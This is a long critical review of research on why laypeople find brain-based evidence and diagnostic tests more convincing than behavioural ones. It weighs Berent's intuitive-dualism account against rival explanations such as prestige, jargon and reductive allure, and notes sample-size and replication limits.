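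The two groups differ by 30 percentage points. With 53 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 48 points, so the experiment only roughly measures the size of the preference. If people's underlying opinions follow a bell curve, a 30-point gap corresponds to an effect size of about 0.8, and a 12-point gap to about 0.3. Even 0.3 is slightly above the average effect of 0.25 for irrelevant neuroscience, although a single question with fixed answers cannot be compared directly with an average over many rating scales.

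Participants who read about the scan also agreed more that the politician had Alzheimer's and should have to resign than those who read about the behavioural test. Irrelevant neuroscience hardly affects agreement, but an MRI scan is relevant to diagnosing dementia, so participants had some reason to let it influence them.

#### How closely did the evidence match?

Munro and Munro kept most of the story the same in both versions. The expert had the same number of years of experience, and the descriptions of his techniques were equally detailed. Participants saw no brain images or test data. Munro and Munro called the expert only "Dr." so that participants could not tell whether he was a physician or a psychologist. This was sensible because, in an earlier experiment about an insanity defence, people found the same testimony less convincing from a psychologist than from a psychiatrist.

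Munro and Munro's account of the story mentions no error rates for either test. Without them, participants had to rely on what they already believed about MRI scans and cognitive tests. The experiment therefore shows which test students think is better, not whether they would favour a brain test they knew to be only as good as the cognitive test.

The students' beliefs were also questionable. Jarrett points out that a diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's always involves cognitive tests, while clinicians use brain scans to rule out other causes of a poor result. These tests come with detailed manuals, but Munro and Munro knew of no comparable formal criteria for reading a structural scan. They were puzzled that people consider scans immune to reliability problems.

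The committee also wanted to know whether the politician could do his job, and a cognitive test is more direct evidence of that than a scan. A scan can show that a brain has shrunk, but it can't measure how well someone remembers a briefing. So the cognitive tests probably deserved more weight, if either kind of evidence did. The students' preference for the scan looks like a mistake, but they may have reasoned correctly from the false belief that MRI is the standard test for Alzheimer's.

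#### When the diagnosis is unwelcome

Munro and Munro wanted to know whether people who disliked a diagnosis would find cognitive tests easier to dismiss than a brain scan. In their study, a politician's Alzheimer's diagnosis was bad news for participants who supported his party, because his replacement would come from the other party.

Participants with a weak party identity rated the scan above the cognitive tests whichever party the politician belonged to. Strong partisans rated the scan only slightly above the tests when he belonged to the opposing party, but far above them when he belonged to their own. This was mainly because they were very dismissive of the tests when the results threatened a politician on their own side. They trusted a scan that threatened him about as much as less partisan students did.

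Agreement with the conclusion therefore mainly affected how much weight people gave to the cognitive tests, perhaps because a pencil-and-paper test is easier to criticise. A student who wants to reject it can say that the politician was tired or that the expert marked him harshly, but may not know enough about MRI to criticise a scan in the same way.

*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, by contrast, found that neuroscience had no appeal for people who disagreed with the conclusion. The two results are still compatible, because the study did not compare neuroscience with other kinds of evidence. Its participants may have rejected unwelcome brain evidence, but they might have rejected unwelcome behavioural evidence even more firmly.

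The finding about strong partisans also rests on few people. Munro and Munro divided the 106 students by type of evidence, the politician's party and strength of party identity, which makes eight groups of about 13. The difference between the average ratings of two groups of 13 has a margin of error of about 0.8 standard deviations either way, so "much higher" and "slightly higher" are hard to tell apart. The overall preference for the scan is more reliable because it compares 53 people with 53.

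*Forever a subjective science* (Behlen, 2016), a later thesis at Towson University, similarly compared an MRI scan with pencil-and-paper tests. Participants again rated the scan as better evidence, and political preference again widened the gap. Behlen also varied whether the language was subjective or objective. If people distrust cognitive tests because they sound subjective, more objective language might have helped, but the wording had little effect. Behlen concluded that future studies need a stronger manipulation. Geoffrey Munro is also named on the thesis record, so this is not an independent replication.

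### Did participants believe that the tests were equal?

Berent describes the matched tests as "equally likely to provide a diagnosis", yet people thought the brain test was more informative. In effect, they rejected what the experimenter had told them.

They might have skimmed or forgotten the sentence, or read it and not believed it. Or they might have accepted that both tests detect autism equally well, but taken "more informative" to mean that a brain recording reveals more about what is going on inside the patient. In that case they would still be going beyond the evidence, but not overestimating the patient's chance of having autism.

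The description leaves some room for misunderstanding, because two tests can be equally likely to provide a diagnosis and still differ in how often the diagnosis is right. Both tests at the imaginary clinic flagged 170 of 1,000 patients, and 80 of those 170 had the condition. Another test might also flag 170 patients, of whom 95 had the condition. It would provide a diagnosis just as often but would be right 56% of the time instead of 47%. If participants read a sentence like Berent's, they could have accepted it and still had a coherent reason to prefer the brain test.

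An experimenter could remove this ambiguity by telling participants that each test detects 80 of 100 patients with autism and wrongly flags 90 of 900 without it. Participants would repeat the numbers back and then estimate the chance that a patient with a positive result has autism. Those who gave a higher estimate for the brain test would be making a measurable error. Others might give the same estimate for both tests and still want the brain test, in which case they would prefer it for reasons other than accuracy. Explaining the error rates more clearly might help the first group but would probably do little for the second.

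Even if participants doubted that the tests were equally informative, the difference between cognitive and noncognitive traits would need an explanation. Inattention, for example, should make people ignore a statement that the tests are equal as often for a sound test as for a false-belief test. The matched-test experiments are therefore better evidence that the preference depends on the trait than of how irrational it is.

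### Does having to choose exaggerate the preference?

Neuroscience tends to have a larger effect when people can compare it with something else, and people are likely to compare matched tests. In Scientific American, Berent asks which of the two tests is better. Participants may take the question to mean that one is better, and those looking for a difference will notice that one test involves the brain.

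When two tests are equally informative, the proportion of people who choose the brain test shows how common that preference is, but little about how strong it is. Someone with no other reason to prefer either test will follow even a slight leaning. If everybody leaned very slightly towards the brain test, everybody would choose it, and the result would look like overwhelming faith in neuroscience.

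Researchers could better measure the strength of this preference by testing how much accuracy people would give up for it. For example, they could keep the false alarm rates equal and ask participants whether they would still choose the brain test if it detected 75% of autism cases and the gaze test detected 80%. If most people switched to the gaze test, the preference would matter little except when the tests were equally accurate. If most kept choosing the brain test until it detected only 60%, they would be willing to miss 20 more of every 100 patients with autism to use it.

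Munro and Munro's experiment suggests that people don't need to compare tests to be more impressed by brain evidence, since each participant read about only one kind. But the experiment didn't state error rates, so participants could have believed that MRI is more accurate. An experimenter could combine the strengths of the two designs by telling one group about a patient's positive brain test and another about a positive gaze test with the same stated error rates, then asking both groups for the probability that the patient has autism.

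Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. By a common rule of thumb, researchers need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2, but only about 25 in each for an effect size of 0.8. Munro and Munro had 53 people per group, so they could easily have missed a small preference.

Comparing the two tests side by side may have magnified people's preference for the brain test. This is less of a problem for Sandoboe and Berent's main finding, that the preference was stronger for thoughts than for sensations, because people faced the same choice for both kinds of trait. The comparison could produce that difference only if it magnified the preference more for thoughts.

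### Other traits, other people and other laboratories

The autism cases compare one cognitive trait with one sensory trait, which differ in more than how material they seem. For example, understanding that Jane has a false belief sounds more sophisticated than noticing a noise, and a layperson may assume that sophisticated abilities need sophisticated equipment. In research on explanations, results vary a good deal between psychological phenomena, and the same could be true of diagnoses. To draw conclusions about thoughts in general, an experimenter needs to test many different ones, just as a pollster needs to survey many voters.

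Besides the dyslexia study with the identical twins, Berent's laboratory has compared a diagnosis of depression based on a spike in brain activity with one based on unusually fast responses. According to Berent and Sansiveri, people drew different conclusions from the brain result, including that the depression was more likely to be innate. Because these studies used other conditions and behavioural measures, it is less likely that people's reactions are due to some peculiarity of autism or eye tracking. But the depression study tested what people infer from a diagnosis, so it doesn't show that the preference for brain tests is stronger for thoughts.

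There is also some disagreement about which traits seem least material. Cruz and Mata (2026), in *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain*, studied why people attribute some psychological phenomena more to the soul or spirit and less to the brain. They found that how strongly people do this depends on the subjective experience of the phenomenon. In Berent's work, thoughts seem less bodily than emotions. Cruz and Mata's title does not fit easily with that order, since it suggests that love, an emotion, seems less bodily than mathematics, a kind of thinking.

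The wording may account for part of the conflict. Someone can say that love belongs to the soul and still expect it to produce a strong, visible response on a brain scan, while doubting that a scan could identify a belief about car keys. An experiment with matched brain and behavioural tests for both love and mathematical ability would help to decide between the two views. People should favour the brain test more for love if the preference follows the order in Cruz and Mata's title, and more for mathematical ability if it follows the division between cognitive and noncognitive traits.

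It is also unclear how far the results apply outside the West. Berent and Sansiveri describe the people who show these intuitions about depression and the brain as educated Western adults, and Munro and Munro's participants were students with an American-style party identity. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, asked people in six populations, some non-Western, which traits continue after death. Participants were more likely to say this of knowledge and desires than of perception and other bodily states. But in every population, most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers.

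This result is less damaging to Sandoboe and Berent than it may seem. Their argument requires people to see thoughts as *less* bodily than sensations, and Barrett and colleagues found a similar difference in their six populations. Berent and Sansiveri likewise say that their predictions about mind and body are strictly relative, and they cite studies in which young children and people in small-scale societies separate mind from body. But a belief about the afterlife is very different from a choice between an eye tracker and a brain recording. People who have little experience of brain scans, or who distrust hospitals, might not prefer a brain test.

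No other laboratory seems to have published a replication of Sandoboe and Berent's experiments. The closest independent evidence is Munro and Munro's study. It supports only the general preference for brain evidence, because its story was about dementia, which affects memory and thinking, and included no sensory condition, such as hearing loss, for comparison.

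## Why would the preference be stronger for thoughts than for sensations?

Berent's explanation is that thoughts cause a discomfort which evidence from the brain relieves. Her argument in Scientific American has four steps:

1. People link sensations to parts of the body, since we see with our eyes and hear with our ears. They don't link thoughts to any body part in the same way, so thoughts seem immaterial, even to people who know that thinking happens in the brain.
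2. People explain each other's actions by their thoughts all the time, but at some level they find it unsettling that something immaterial can move a body.
3. The brain is part of the body. If the brain moved the hand, one part of the body moved another, and the mystery disappears.
4. Brain evidence is therefore most attractive when a trait seems least physical.

The discomfort supposedly comes from a conflict between two ways of understanding the world, which the psychologist Paul Bloom described in 2004. Berent (2023) explains the idea in *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*. Babies expect an object to move only when something touches it, and even newborns are surprised if one ball hits another and the second ball starts moving late. A hand is also an object, but when people see a hand reach for a bottle, they infer that the person believes the bottle contains water,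 and a belief can't touch a hand. Bloom proposed that people resolve the conflict by treating mental states as non-physical.

This origin story doesn't fully fit Berent's argument. If people resolve the conflict by deciding that thoughts aren't physical, there should be no discomfort left for brain evidence to relieve. Berent could reply that the solution is only partial, because it explains why a thought doesn't have to behave like a ball but makes it harder to see how a thought could move a hand.

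### The brain-scan paradox

People think thoughts are less likely than sensations to show up in a brain scan, yet their preference for the brain test is stronger for thoughts. Both findings could hold because a test can miss most cases and still be informative when it comes out positive. Berent's account offers another explanation. When people are asked whether a scan would detect a belief, they rely on the feeling that beliefs aren't bodily and answer that it probably wouldn't. In the diagnosis task, the experimenter has already told them that a spike reveals the belief. The spike then makes the belief seem physical rather than immaterial, which is a relief because they didn't expect it.

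Both responses could therefore come from the same intuition, but it doesn't guarantee the second. Somebody who feels that beliefs aren't in the brain could just as well conclude that a brain recording is the wrong tool for detecting them, and trust the stare instead. If Sandoboe and Berent had found a stronger preference for the brain test for sensations, dualism could have explained that too, and more simply. Only the claims about discomfort and relief lead to the prediction that Sandoboe and Berent confirmed. Most of the research is about whether thoughts seem immaterial, and there is much less evidence on discomfort and relief.

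### Copying the body and losing it

Much of the evidence that thoughts seem immaterial comes from two tasks in which participants imagine a situation. In the replica task, they imagine that someone grows an exact copy of an adult's body, including the brain, and say which of the person's traits the copy would have. In the afterlife task, they say which traits would persist after death. People should expect traits that seem bodily to appear in the copy but not in the afterlife, and the opposite for traits that seem immaterial. Using both tasks lets researchers check that participants aren't just reluctant to attribute certain traits to anyone in a strange situation.

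Berent gave both tasks to 240 people recruited online. Half of the 80 traits were knowledge and beliefs, such as having a concept of a person, and half were actions and emotions, such as squatting and fear. Participants were less likely to expect the copy to have the knowledge and beliefs than the actions and emotions. The difference was 0.93 in log-odds, so a participant with a 50% chance of expecting a belief to carry over would have about a 72% chance of expecting an emotion to.

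In the afterlife task, participants should have favoured knowledge and beliefs, but they did so only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. *How to Tell a Dualist?* (Berent, 2023) reports a clearer result from another experiment. Participants thought knowledge was more likely than sensory, motor and emotional traits to appear in the afterlife, but they did not think it was more likely to appear in a replica.

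The afterlife results matter because the replica results can also be explained without dualism. A copy that somebody grows sounds like a clone, and a clone wouldn't know what the original person had learned. A participant who overlooked the statement that the copy preserves the brain could therefore say that the copy lacks the person's knowledge. People do think of knowledge as learned. When Berent asked another 242 people which of the 80 traits are inborn, they were less likely to pick knowledge and beliefs than actions and emotions. The gap was 2.54 in log-odds, far wider than in the replica task.

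People also don't treat the mind as completely separate from the body. In *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, a study of people with and without a history of self-injury, participants again expected a replica to preserve thoughts less than emotions and actions. But on average they thought a person's psychological traits were more likely to persist in a replica than in the afterlife, as a materialist would. This result, like the afterlife answers that Barrett and colleagues collected, is compatible with Berent's account, which requires only a relative difference between thoughts and sensations.

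However, Berent thinks that dualism competes with essentialism, which makes important psychological traits seem to be part of the body. According to Berent and Sansiveri, whether a trait seems bodily depends on the "seesaw balance" between the two. This is plausible, since people often have conflicting intuitions. But unless researchers can say in advance which tendency will be stronger, they could use the account to explain almost any answer people give about replicas or the afterlife.

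### Can a thought move an arm?

In *Can the Mind Command the Body?* (2021), Berent tested the claim about discomfort. The first of the paper's five experiments compared thoughts with matched perceptions, such as thinking about a cup and seeing one. This comparison is closer to the autism cases than one between beliefs and emotions would be. Participants considered the thought less detectable in the brain than the perception and more likely to exist in the afterlife.

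In the other four experiments, participants judged that thoughts were less likely than perceptions to cause behaviour. They may have been right, whatever their intuitions about the mind, because people often think about coffee without reaching for anything, while someone who sees a mug at least has something to reach for. Participants also found it more remarkable for a mental state to move an arm than to activate the brain. Ordinary knowledge could explain this too, since thinking always involves brain activity but only sometimes leads to movement.

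Participants found thoughts remarkable as causes when Berent described them in mental terms, such as "thinking", but not in physical terms, such as "activation". If participants were only considering how often thoughts lead to actions, the wording should have made little difference. This result is the most direct evidence that describing a cause as physical makes it less puzzling.

The comparison between arms and brains also helps with a difficulty in the autism example. A spike in brain activity and a stare are both physical effects of the patient's surprise, so both tests show a mental state affecting the body, and both should be unsettling. Berent's account works only if the spike is less unsettling than the stare, and her participants did find it less remarkable for the mind to affect the brain than to move an arm. Alternatively, people may regard the spike as the surprise itself, in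 which case nothing immaterial has to act on the body.

But a cause can be remarkable without making anyone uncomfortable. People might rate it as remarkable that a magnet moves a paper clip without touching it, yet enjoy watching it. These experiments also asked about the causes of actions, not about which diagnostic test is better. Sandoboe and Berent found that people preferred brain tests more strongly for traits that surprised them more, but this correlation doesn't show that the brain test reduces the surprise, or that people choose it for that reason. To show that, researchers would have to measure people's surprise before and after they learn about the brain activity. If Berent is right, surprise should fall more for thoughts than for sensations, and the people whose surprise falls most should have the strongest preference for the brain test.

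### Autistic people and men

If dualism arises from the conflict between physics and mindreading (working out what other people think and want), people who are less skilled at mindreading should be less dualist. Berent, Theodore and Valencia tested this in 2022 with autistic people, who were more likely to see the body and mind as one, according to Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022). Dualist intuitions also correlated with mindreading ability, as Berent notes in her later study of men and women.

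She ran that study because earlier research had found that men were slightly worse at mindreading than women. The men in her sample also did somewhat worse on a test with 20 short stories. In one, Lisa last saw Jacob asleep on the beach, but he has since gone swimming. Participants had to say quickly whether Lisa believes he is asleep.

The men were more likely than the women to expect knowledge and beliefs to appear in a replica of the body. If a woman had a 50% chance of expecting a piece of knowledge to appear, a comparable man would have about a 73% chance. Men and women did not differ significantly on actions and emotions. Berent takes this as a sign that the men really did see thoughts as more bodily, because a general tendency to answer "yes" would have affected every trait.

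The sex difference was less selective in the afterlife task, where men's odds of saying that a trait would persist were about half of women's for both beliefs and emotions. This could mean that men think of the whole mind as more bodily than women do, or only that fewer of the men believed in an afterlife.

Berent also gave each participant a dualism score, based on how differently they treated thoughts and other traits in the two tasks. The scores had a correlation of 0.24 with accuracy on the mindreading test, so the test accounted for about 6% of the variation in dualism. Inattention could explain part of even this modest link. A careless participant will make mistakes about Lisa and Jacob and answer questions about replicas more or less at random. Random answers don't distinguish between thoughts and emotions, so the participant will score low on both mindreading and dualism. Berent excluded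 one clearly inattentive person and some people with extreme responses, but that would not remove everyone who was a little distracted. She acknowledges that the correlation doesn't show that mindreading causes dualism.

The studies of autistic people and men are mainly evidence about where dualism comes from. They would tell us more about brain tests if the participants had also chosen between matched brain and behavioural tests. The study of men and women did not include such a choice. If Berent is right, autistic people and men should show less of an *extra* preference for the brain test when the trait is a thought rather than a sensation. Testing this would be useful because general admiration for brain technology gives no reason to expect it.

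### Can people be dualists without knowing it?

The main objection to Berent's account is that if dualism makes brain evidence attractive, people who openly endorse dualism should find it especially attractive. Hook and Farah found that dualists were no more swayed by brain images than other people. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues used a dualism questionnaire in their experiments on explanations, and it did not predict who would be swayed either.

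She replies that the relevant dualism is tacit. A questionnaire measures what people are prepared to say about the mind, which may depend on their religion or education. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness* surveyed people using the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They generally agreed that digestion is physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul tended to see consciousness as less physical. A person's answers may therefore reveal more about their religious beliefs than about how they would react to being shown a spike in brain activity.

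The reply would be too convenient if nobody could measure tacit dualism. Berent and Sansiveri tried to measure it with a sorting task. Participants saw a word below a pair of labels, such as "mind" and "airy", and had to decide quickly whether the word belonged to either label. If people already associate the two labels, they should respond faster and more accurately because the labels are easier to treat as one group.

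In the first two experiments, each with 32 students, Berent and Sansiveri paired "body" and "mind" with either "object" (chair, ball) or "stuff" (water, mud). Students sorted body words more easily when "body" appeared with "object", but the pairing made no difference for mind words. This suggests that minds don't seem like objects, but it doesn't show that they seem immaterial, because people who rated the labels separately considered "stuff" clearly material.

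The next three experiments therefore used "solid" (brick, table) and "airy" (wind, smoke). Students now sorted words for thoughts, such as "belief" and "idea", faster and more accurately when "mind" appeared with "airy". They sorted body words better with "solid".

The last two experiments, with 60 and 80 participants, also included questionnaires about the mind and the afterlife. Berent and Sansiveri looked separately at the people who rejected dualism on both questionnaires, 16 in one experiment and 28 in the other. Both groups still sorted mind words more accurately when the words were paired with "airy". The larger group also sorted them faster, but the pairing didn't affect the smaller group's speed.

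Someone can therefore reject dualism on a questionnaire and still associate the mind with air and smoke. This makes Berent's reply more credible, because it shows that a questionnaire like Hook and Farah's could miss something. But Berent and Sansiveri call the 16 physicalists in the smaller group "staunch", which is too strong. Those 16 averaged 2.65 on the questionnaire about mind and body, where 1 is the most physicalist score, 3 is neutral and 5 is the most dualist. The 28 people in the larger group averaged 2.77. Many of them may have been undecided and leaned only slightly towards physicalism, so it is less surprising that they showed signs of dualism.

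The association may also have little to do with the mind. "Belief" and "idea" are abstract words, while "hand" and "brick" name things a person can touch. Participants could have found it natural to group ideas with smoke simply because neither is solid, even though smoke is physical. Words such as "inflation" and "justice" might also go better with "airy" than with "solid", and few people would take that as evidence of intuitive dualism. The experiments did not compare words for mental states with other abstract words.

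Berent and Sansiveri also did not compare thoughts with sensations. In one experiment, which used the labels "object" and "stuff", they replaced thoughts with emotions and found much the same results. The later experiments used only words for thoughts. The results therefore bear on whether the mind as a whole seems less physical than the body, whereas Berent's account of the brain tests depends on a difference within the mind.

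Most importantly, participants did not judge any explanations or choose any diagnostic tests. The sorting task may detect tacit dualism, but it hasn't yet shown that tacit dualists find brain evidence more convincing. Researchers could give the same people the sorting task and a choice between matched brain and behavioural tests. If the people who most strongly associated "mind" with "airy" also most strongly preferred the brain test, the objection would be much weaker. If the two were unrelated, Berent could no longer blame the questionnaire.

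### Is love less physical than mathematics?

Cruz and Mata provide independent evidence for tacit dualism, but they disagree with Berent about which parts of the mind seem immaterial. Their participants attributed phenomena that involve strong subjective experience, such as falling in love, more to the soul and less to the brain than phenomena that involve little subjective experience, such as reading a map.

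Cruz and Mata also found that people leaned more towards the soul, and less towards the brain, as the source of phenomena such as falling in love when they answered quickly than when they took their time. Speed made no such difference for phenomena such as reading a map. This supports Berent's reply to the main objection, since it suggests that people have a dualist intuition which they correct on reflection. A questionnaire that gives them time to think may record only the corrected answer.

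However, Berent's participants thought that emotions were more bodily than thoughts, and love is an emotion. An earlier thesis, *Intuitive dualism and lay beliefs about science* (Cruz, 2021), found a similar contrast. Its participants rated how strongly they associated ten psychological domains with material and immaterial parts of a person. How material a domain seemed depended on how much introspective access people felt they had to it.

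The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to, because something can be outside the brain and still be in the body. Cognition and Culture reports a 2009 study by Winer and colleagues in which first-graders tended to locate happiness and sadness in the heart, and cognitive processes such as remembering facts in the brain. Since the heart is a physical organ, the children were still treating emotions as physical. The tendency to locate emotions in the heart fades with age, but adults still talk about broken hearts, and some may say that love doesn't come from the brain because they associate it with the chest.

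This can't be the whole explanation, because Berent's participants also thought that emotions were more likely than thoughts to show up in the brain, though the emotions may have been different. Berent and Sansiveri cite research in which people expected basic emotions to show up in the brain more than other emotions. Fear makes the heart race and has a recognisable facial expression, whereas falling in love can take months and involves beliefs about another person. Reading a map is an unusual example of thinking because it relies on vision. People could judge, without contradiction, that fear is more physical than a belief and that love is less physical than map-reading.

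The questions also differed. Berent asked whether a trait would show up in the brain, and Cruz and Mata asked about its source, so the answers need not conflict. "Soul" may also suggest that something is noble or profound, so people might attribute love to the soul because they value love.

The two views of sensations are harder to reconcile. A person who is hypersensitive to sound has a vivid, unpleasant experience, while working out where Jane will look for her keys hardly feels like anything. If a strong subjective experience makes a trait seem immaterial, the sensitivity to sound should seem less physical than the reasoning about Jane. On Berent's account, people should then prefer the brain test more strongly in the sound case, but Sandoboe and Berent found the opposite. Either subjective experience influences people differently when they think about diagnosis, or the preference for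 brain tests depends on something other than how immaterial a trait seems.

Cruz and Mata's findings about science also raise a problem for Berent's last step. They found correlational and experimental evidence that people think science can explain a phenomenon better when they believe it is based in the brain. People might therefore be more sceptical of a scientific instrument when a trait seems immaterial. But explaining a trait is different from detecting it, so someone who doubts that science will ever explain love might still be very impressed by a scanner that could tell who was in love.

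## Which other explanations fit the evidence?

Berent's account has several rivals, most of which don't require people to be dualists. People might like long or technical explanations, admire neuroscience, prefer explanations from more basic sciences, or regard the brain as what makes the mind work. Psychologists proposed these ideas to explain why irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying, and the experiments behind them did not use matched tests. Most of the ideas could explain a general preference for brain tests, but they less easily explain why Sandoboe and Berent found a stronger preference when the trait was a thought than when it was a sensation.

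### Length and jargon

Earlier experiments that controlled for length padded the explanations without neuroscience, but padding can make an explanation worse. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* therefore also shortened the explanations with neuroscience, so it had a long and a short version of each kind.

In one study, 381 people (322 according to the paper's abstract) rated explanations of four of the original 18 phenomena, including babies' ability to do simple arithmetic, on a scale from −3 to +3. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Length and neuroscience raised ratings independently, so length can't account for the appeal of neuroscience. Both gains were small, at about an eighth of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 1.8 points. Replacing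 a circular explanation with a good one raised ratings about three times as much.

The same researchers tested the effect of jargon on 170 other people. Some read explanations that mentioned the brain in plain terms, such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and others read about "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". Average ratings were about 0.29 in both groups, compared with −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience. Mentioning the brain in plain terms seems to raise ratings as much as using technical ones.

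The comparison between plain and technical language is more reliable than the comparison with no neuroscience. The ratings without neuroscience came from the length experiment, for which the paper describes no attention check, while the researchers dropped 50 people from the jargon experiment for failing one. Some of the gap between −0.03 and 0.29 could therefore come from differences between the two experiments' participants.

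Technical-looking details impress people in other settings. Fernandez-Duque (2017), in *Lay Theories of the Mind/Brain Relationship and the Allure of Neuroscience*, cites experiments in which a nonsense equation made a scientific abstract seem better and a chemical formula made people expect more from a medicine. Jargon might therefore make a brain test more appealing if an experimenter described it in more technical terms than the behavioural test. But the same terms would add as much appeal when the patient is sensitive to sound as when the patient misjudges somebody's beliefs. Neither length nor jargon predicts that people will prefer the brain test more strongly when it concerns thoughts.

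### Admiration for neuroscience

People could also treat a mention of the brain as a sign of good science. In another experiment for *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, 260 people saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or said that both were equal. They picked the good explanation this often:

| Which explanation contained neuroscience? | Good explanation chosen |
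|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

The paper concludes that neuroscience is effective at disguising bad explanations. But if a sentence about the brain hid the circularity, people should also have struggled when both explanations contained such a sentence. Instead, they did at least as well as they did without any neuroscience. It seems more likely that people count neuroscience in an explanation's favour, which gives neither explanation an advantage when both include it.

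Participants' reasons support this reading. Most of those who mentioned the brain thought it made the explanation better, and one wrote that "brain scans and timing seem more accurate". Others were unimpressed, including an undergraduate who objected that naming frontal lobe areas "just states where the processing is occurring". Undergraduates credited the brain about twice as often as Mechanical Turk workers did. They were also mainly responsible for the drop in the proportion of participants who chose the good explanation when only the circular one contained neuroscience. Among Mechanical Turk workers, that proportion was not significantly lower than when neither explanation contained neuroscience.

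If neuroscience makes explanations more appealing because it is prestigious, other prestigious sciences should do the same. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues tested this in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015) by adding irrelevant sentences from different sciences to the same explanations. For example, in explanations of mental rotation, in which people imagine an object turning, the neuroscience sentence was about activity in the parietal and occipital lobes. The natural science sentence was about a correlation between variation in the ApoE gene and performance on the task, and the social science sentence was about a link between industrialisation and the perception of complex objects.

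Neuroscience won every comparison. These were its advantages on a seven-point scale:

| Students | Over no added sentence | Over social science | Over natural science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0.88 | – | – |
| 90 | 0.48 | 0.31 | – |
| 96 | – | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 108 | – | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The students admired neuroscience most, then the other natural sciences, and then the social sciences. Yet they rated the natural science sentences only 0.20 points higher than the social science ones in one experiment, and 0.07 points lower in the next. A large difference in prestige therefore made little difference to the ratings. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* also found that people's opinion of a science's prestige did not predict how often they chose its methods to answer research questions.

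The natural science sentences might have been less convincing because they were lower in quality or less relevant to the explanations. Fernandez-Duque and his co-authors asked 39 more students each to judge sentences from one of the three fields, without the surrounding explanations, and the natural science sentences scored slightly higher than the neuroscience ones. But that is only about 13 students per field, and a sentence can seem good in isolation yet be irrelevant to an explanation. For example, one natural science sentence described the mathematics behind a video that participants had watched, while the matching neuroscience sentence mentioned brain areas that process motion, which is more relevant to the people watching. The researchers acknowledge that relevance may be part of what makes an argument good.

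These results count against prestige as the main reason people find irrelevant neuroscience appealing, but prestige could still contribute to a general preference for brain tests. Neither prestige nor a general faith in brain recordings can explain why the preference is stronger for thoughts.

*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* points instead to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and find fault with evidence against it. But it isn't clear why participants would want the brain test to be right about a stranger's beliefs more than about the stranger's hearing.

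### Reductive allure

Many scientists and philosophers arrange the sciences in a hierarchy, from social science through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. A reductive explanation accounts for something at one level in terms of the level below, as when a chemist explains a molecule's behaviour by its atoms. Because such explanations are often good, people may have learned to like their form, even when the lower-level information contributes nothing. If so, neuroscience appeals to people because it is the level below psychology. Genes might add less appeal to a psychological explanation because they are further down the hierarchy.

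In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2016), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether people generally prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science. They wrote good and bad explanations of phenomena from six sciences and added irrelevant information from the science immediately below to some of them, such as chemistry to an explanation in biology. The addition raised ratings across the sciences, but Fernandez-Duque notes that the effect was largest when neuroscience was added to psychology. A general preference for more basic sciences could therefore explain part of the appeal of neuroscience, but something about the mind and the brain seems to add to it.

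Two later studies cast doubt on whether people have this general taste. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, 82 people read research questions without any explanations. One question was why people who answer very quickly in a word-association task tend to say words that *sound* like the target, while slower answers tend to have a similar meaning. Participants ticked every method that could help scientists answer the question, from "analyzing atomic structure" to "analyzing society-level statistics", and then chose the best one. Choosing between "analyzing neural activity" and "analyzing human behavior" for a psychological question is more like choosing a diagnostic test than rating an explanation is.

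When people had to name the best method, they chose one from the question's own science 58% of the time and one from a more basic science 39% of the time. They rarely chose a science more than one level down. They chose the science one level down in 31% of the trials where it was available, the one two levels down in 6%, and the one three levels down in 1%.

Psychology was again a partial exception. After excluding questions about neuroscience, the researchers found that the odds of choosing the next science down were 1.55 times as high for psychological questions as for the average question, which would turn a 40% chance into about 51%. The researchers didn't consider this a strong preference, and it disappeared when participants could choose as many methods as they liked. Analysing human behaviour was then the most popular method overall. Participants evidently thought behaviour was worth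 studying, but leaned towards the brain when they could choose only one method. This fits the suspicion that making people choose between matched tests magnifies a slight preference.

In a more direct challenge, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce the reductive allure in three preregistered online experiments, although some of their materials and procedures were identical to the original ones. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. If irrelevant chemistry doesn't draw people to explanations in biology, a general preference for more basic sciences can't explain why irrelevant neuroscience draws them to explanations in psychology. If neuroscience has lost its appeal too, the reductive account could still be right about the earlier results, but the effect left to explain would be smaller.

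The reductive account seems to predict that, in matched tests, people will prefer brain evidence equally for thoughts and sensations, because a false belief and a sensitivity to sound are both psychological and the brain is one level below both. A defender could reply that hearing already seems bodily to laypeople, so a brain recording takes them down a level only when the trait is a thought. That would explain the stronger preference for brain evidence about thoughts, but it relies on Berent's premise that thoughts seem less physical than sensations. The reductive account would then be an alternative to her claim about discomfort and relief, but would not challenge her claim about intuitive dualism.

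### The brain as the engine of the mind

Fernandez-Duque and his co-authors prefer the idea that people think of the brain as the engine of the mind. On this view, neuroscience convinces people more than genetics does because it seems more relevant, as it is about the organ that does the thinking. In his later chapter, Fernandez-Duque connects this idea with reductive allure, since the brain is also the level of explanation just below the mind. He limits the idea to educated people in Western cultures.

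If relevance matters, irrelevant psychology might work as well as irrelevant neuroscience, because psychology is at least as relevant to the mind. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues left this question open, but the length experiment provides a partial answer. Its padding used only psychological terms, and people still rated explanations with neuroscience higher when length was equal. So mentioning the brain in particular helps, perhaps because people assume it is a cause.

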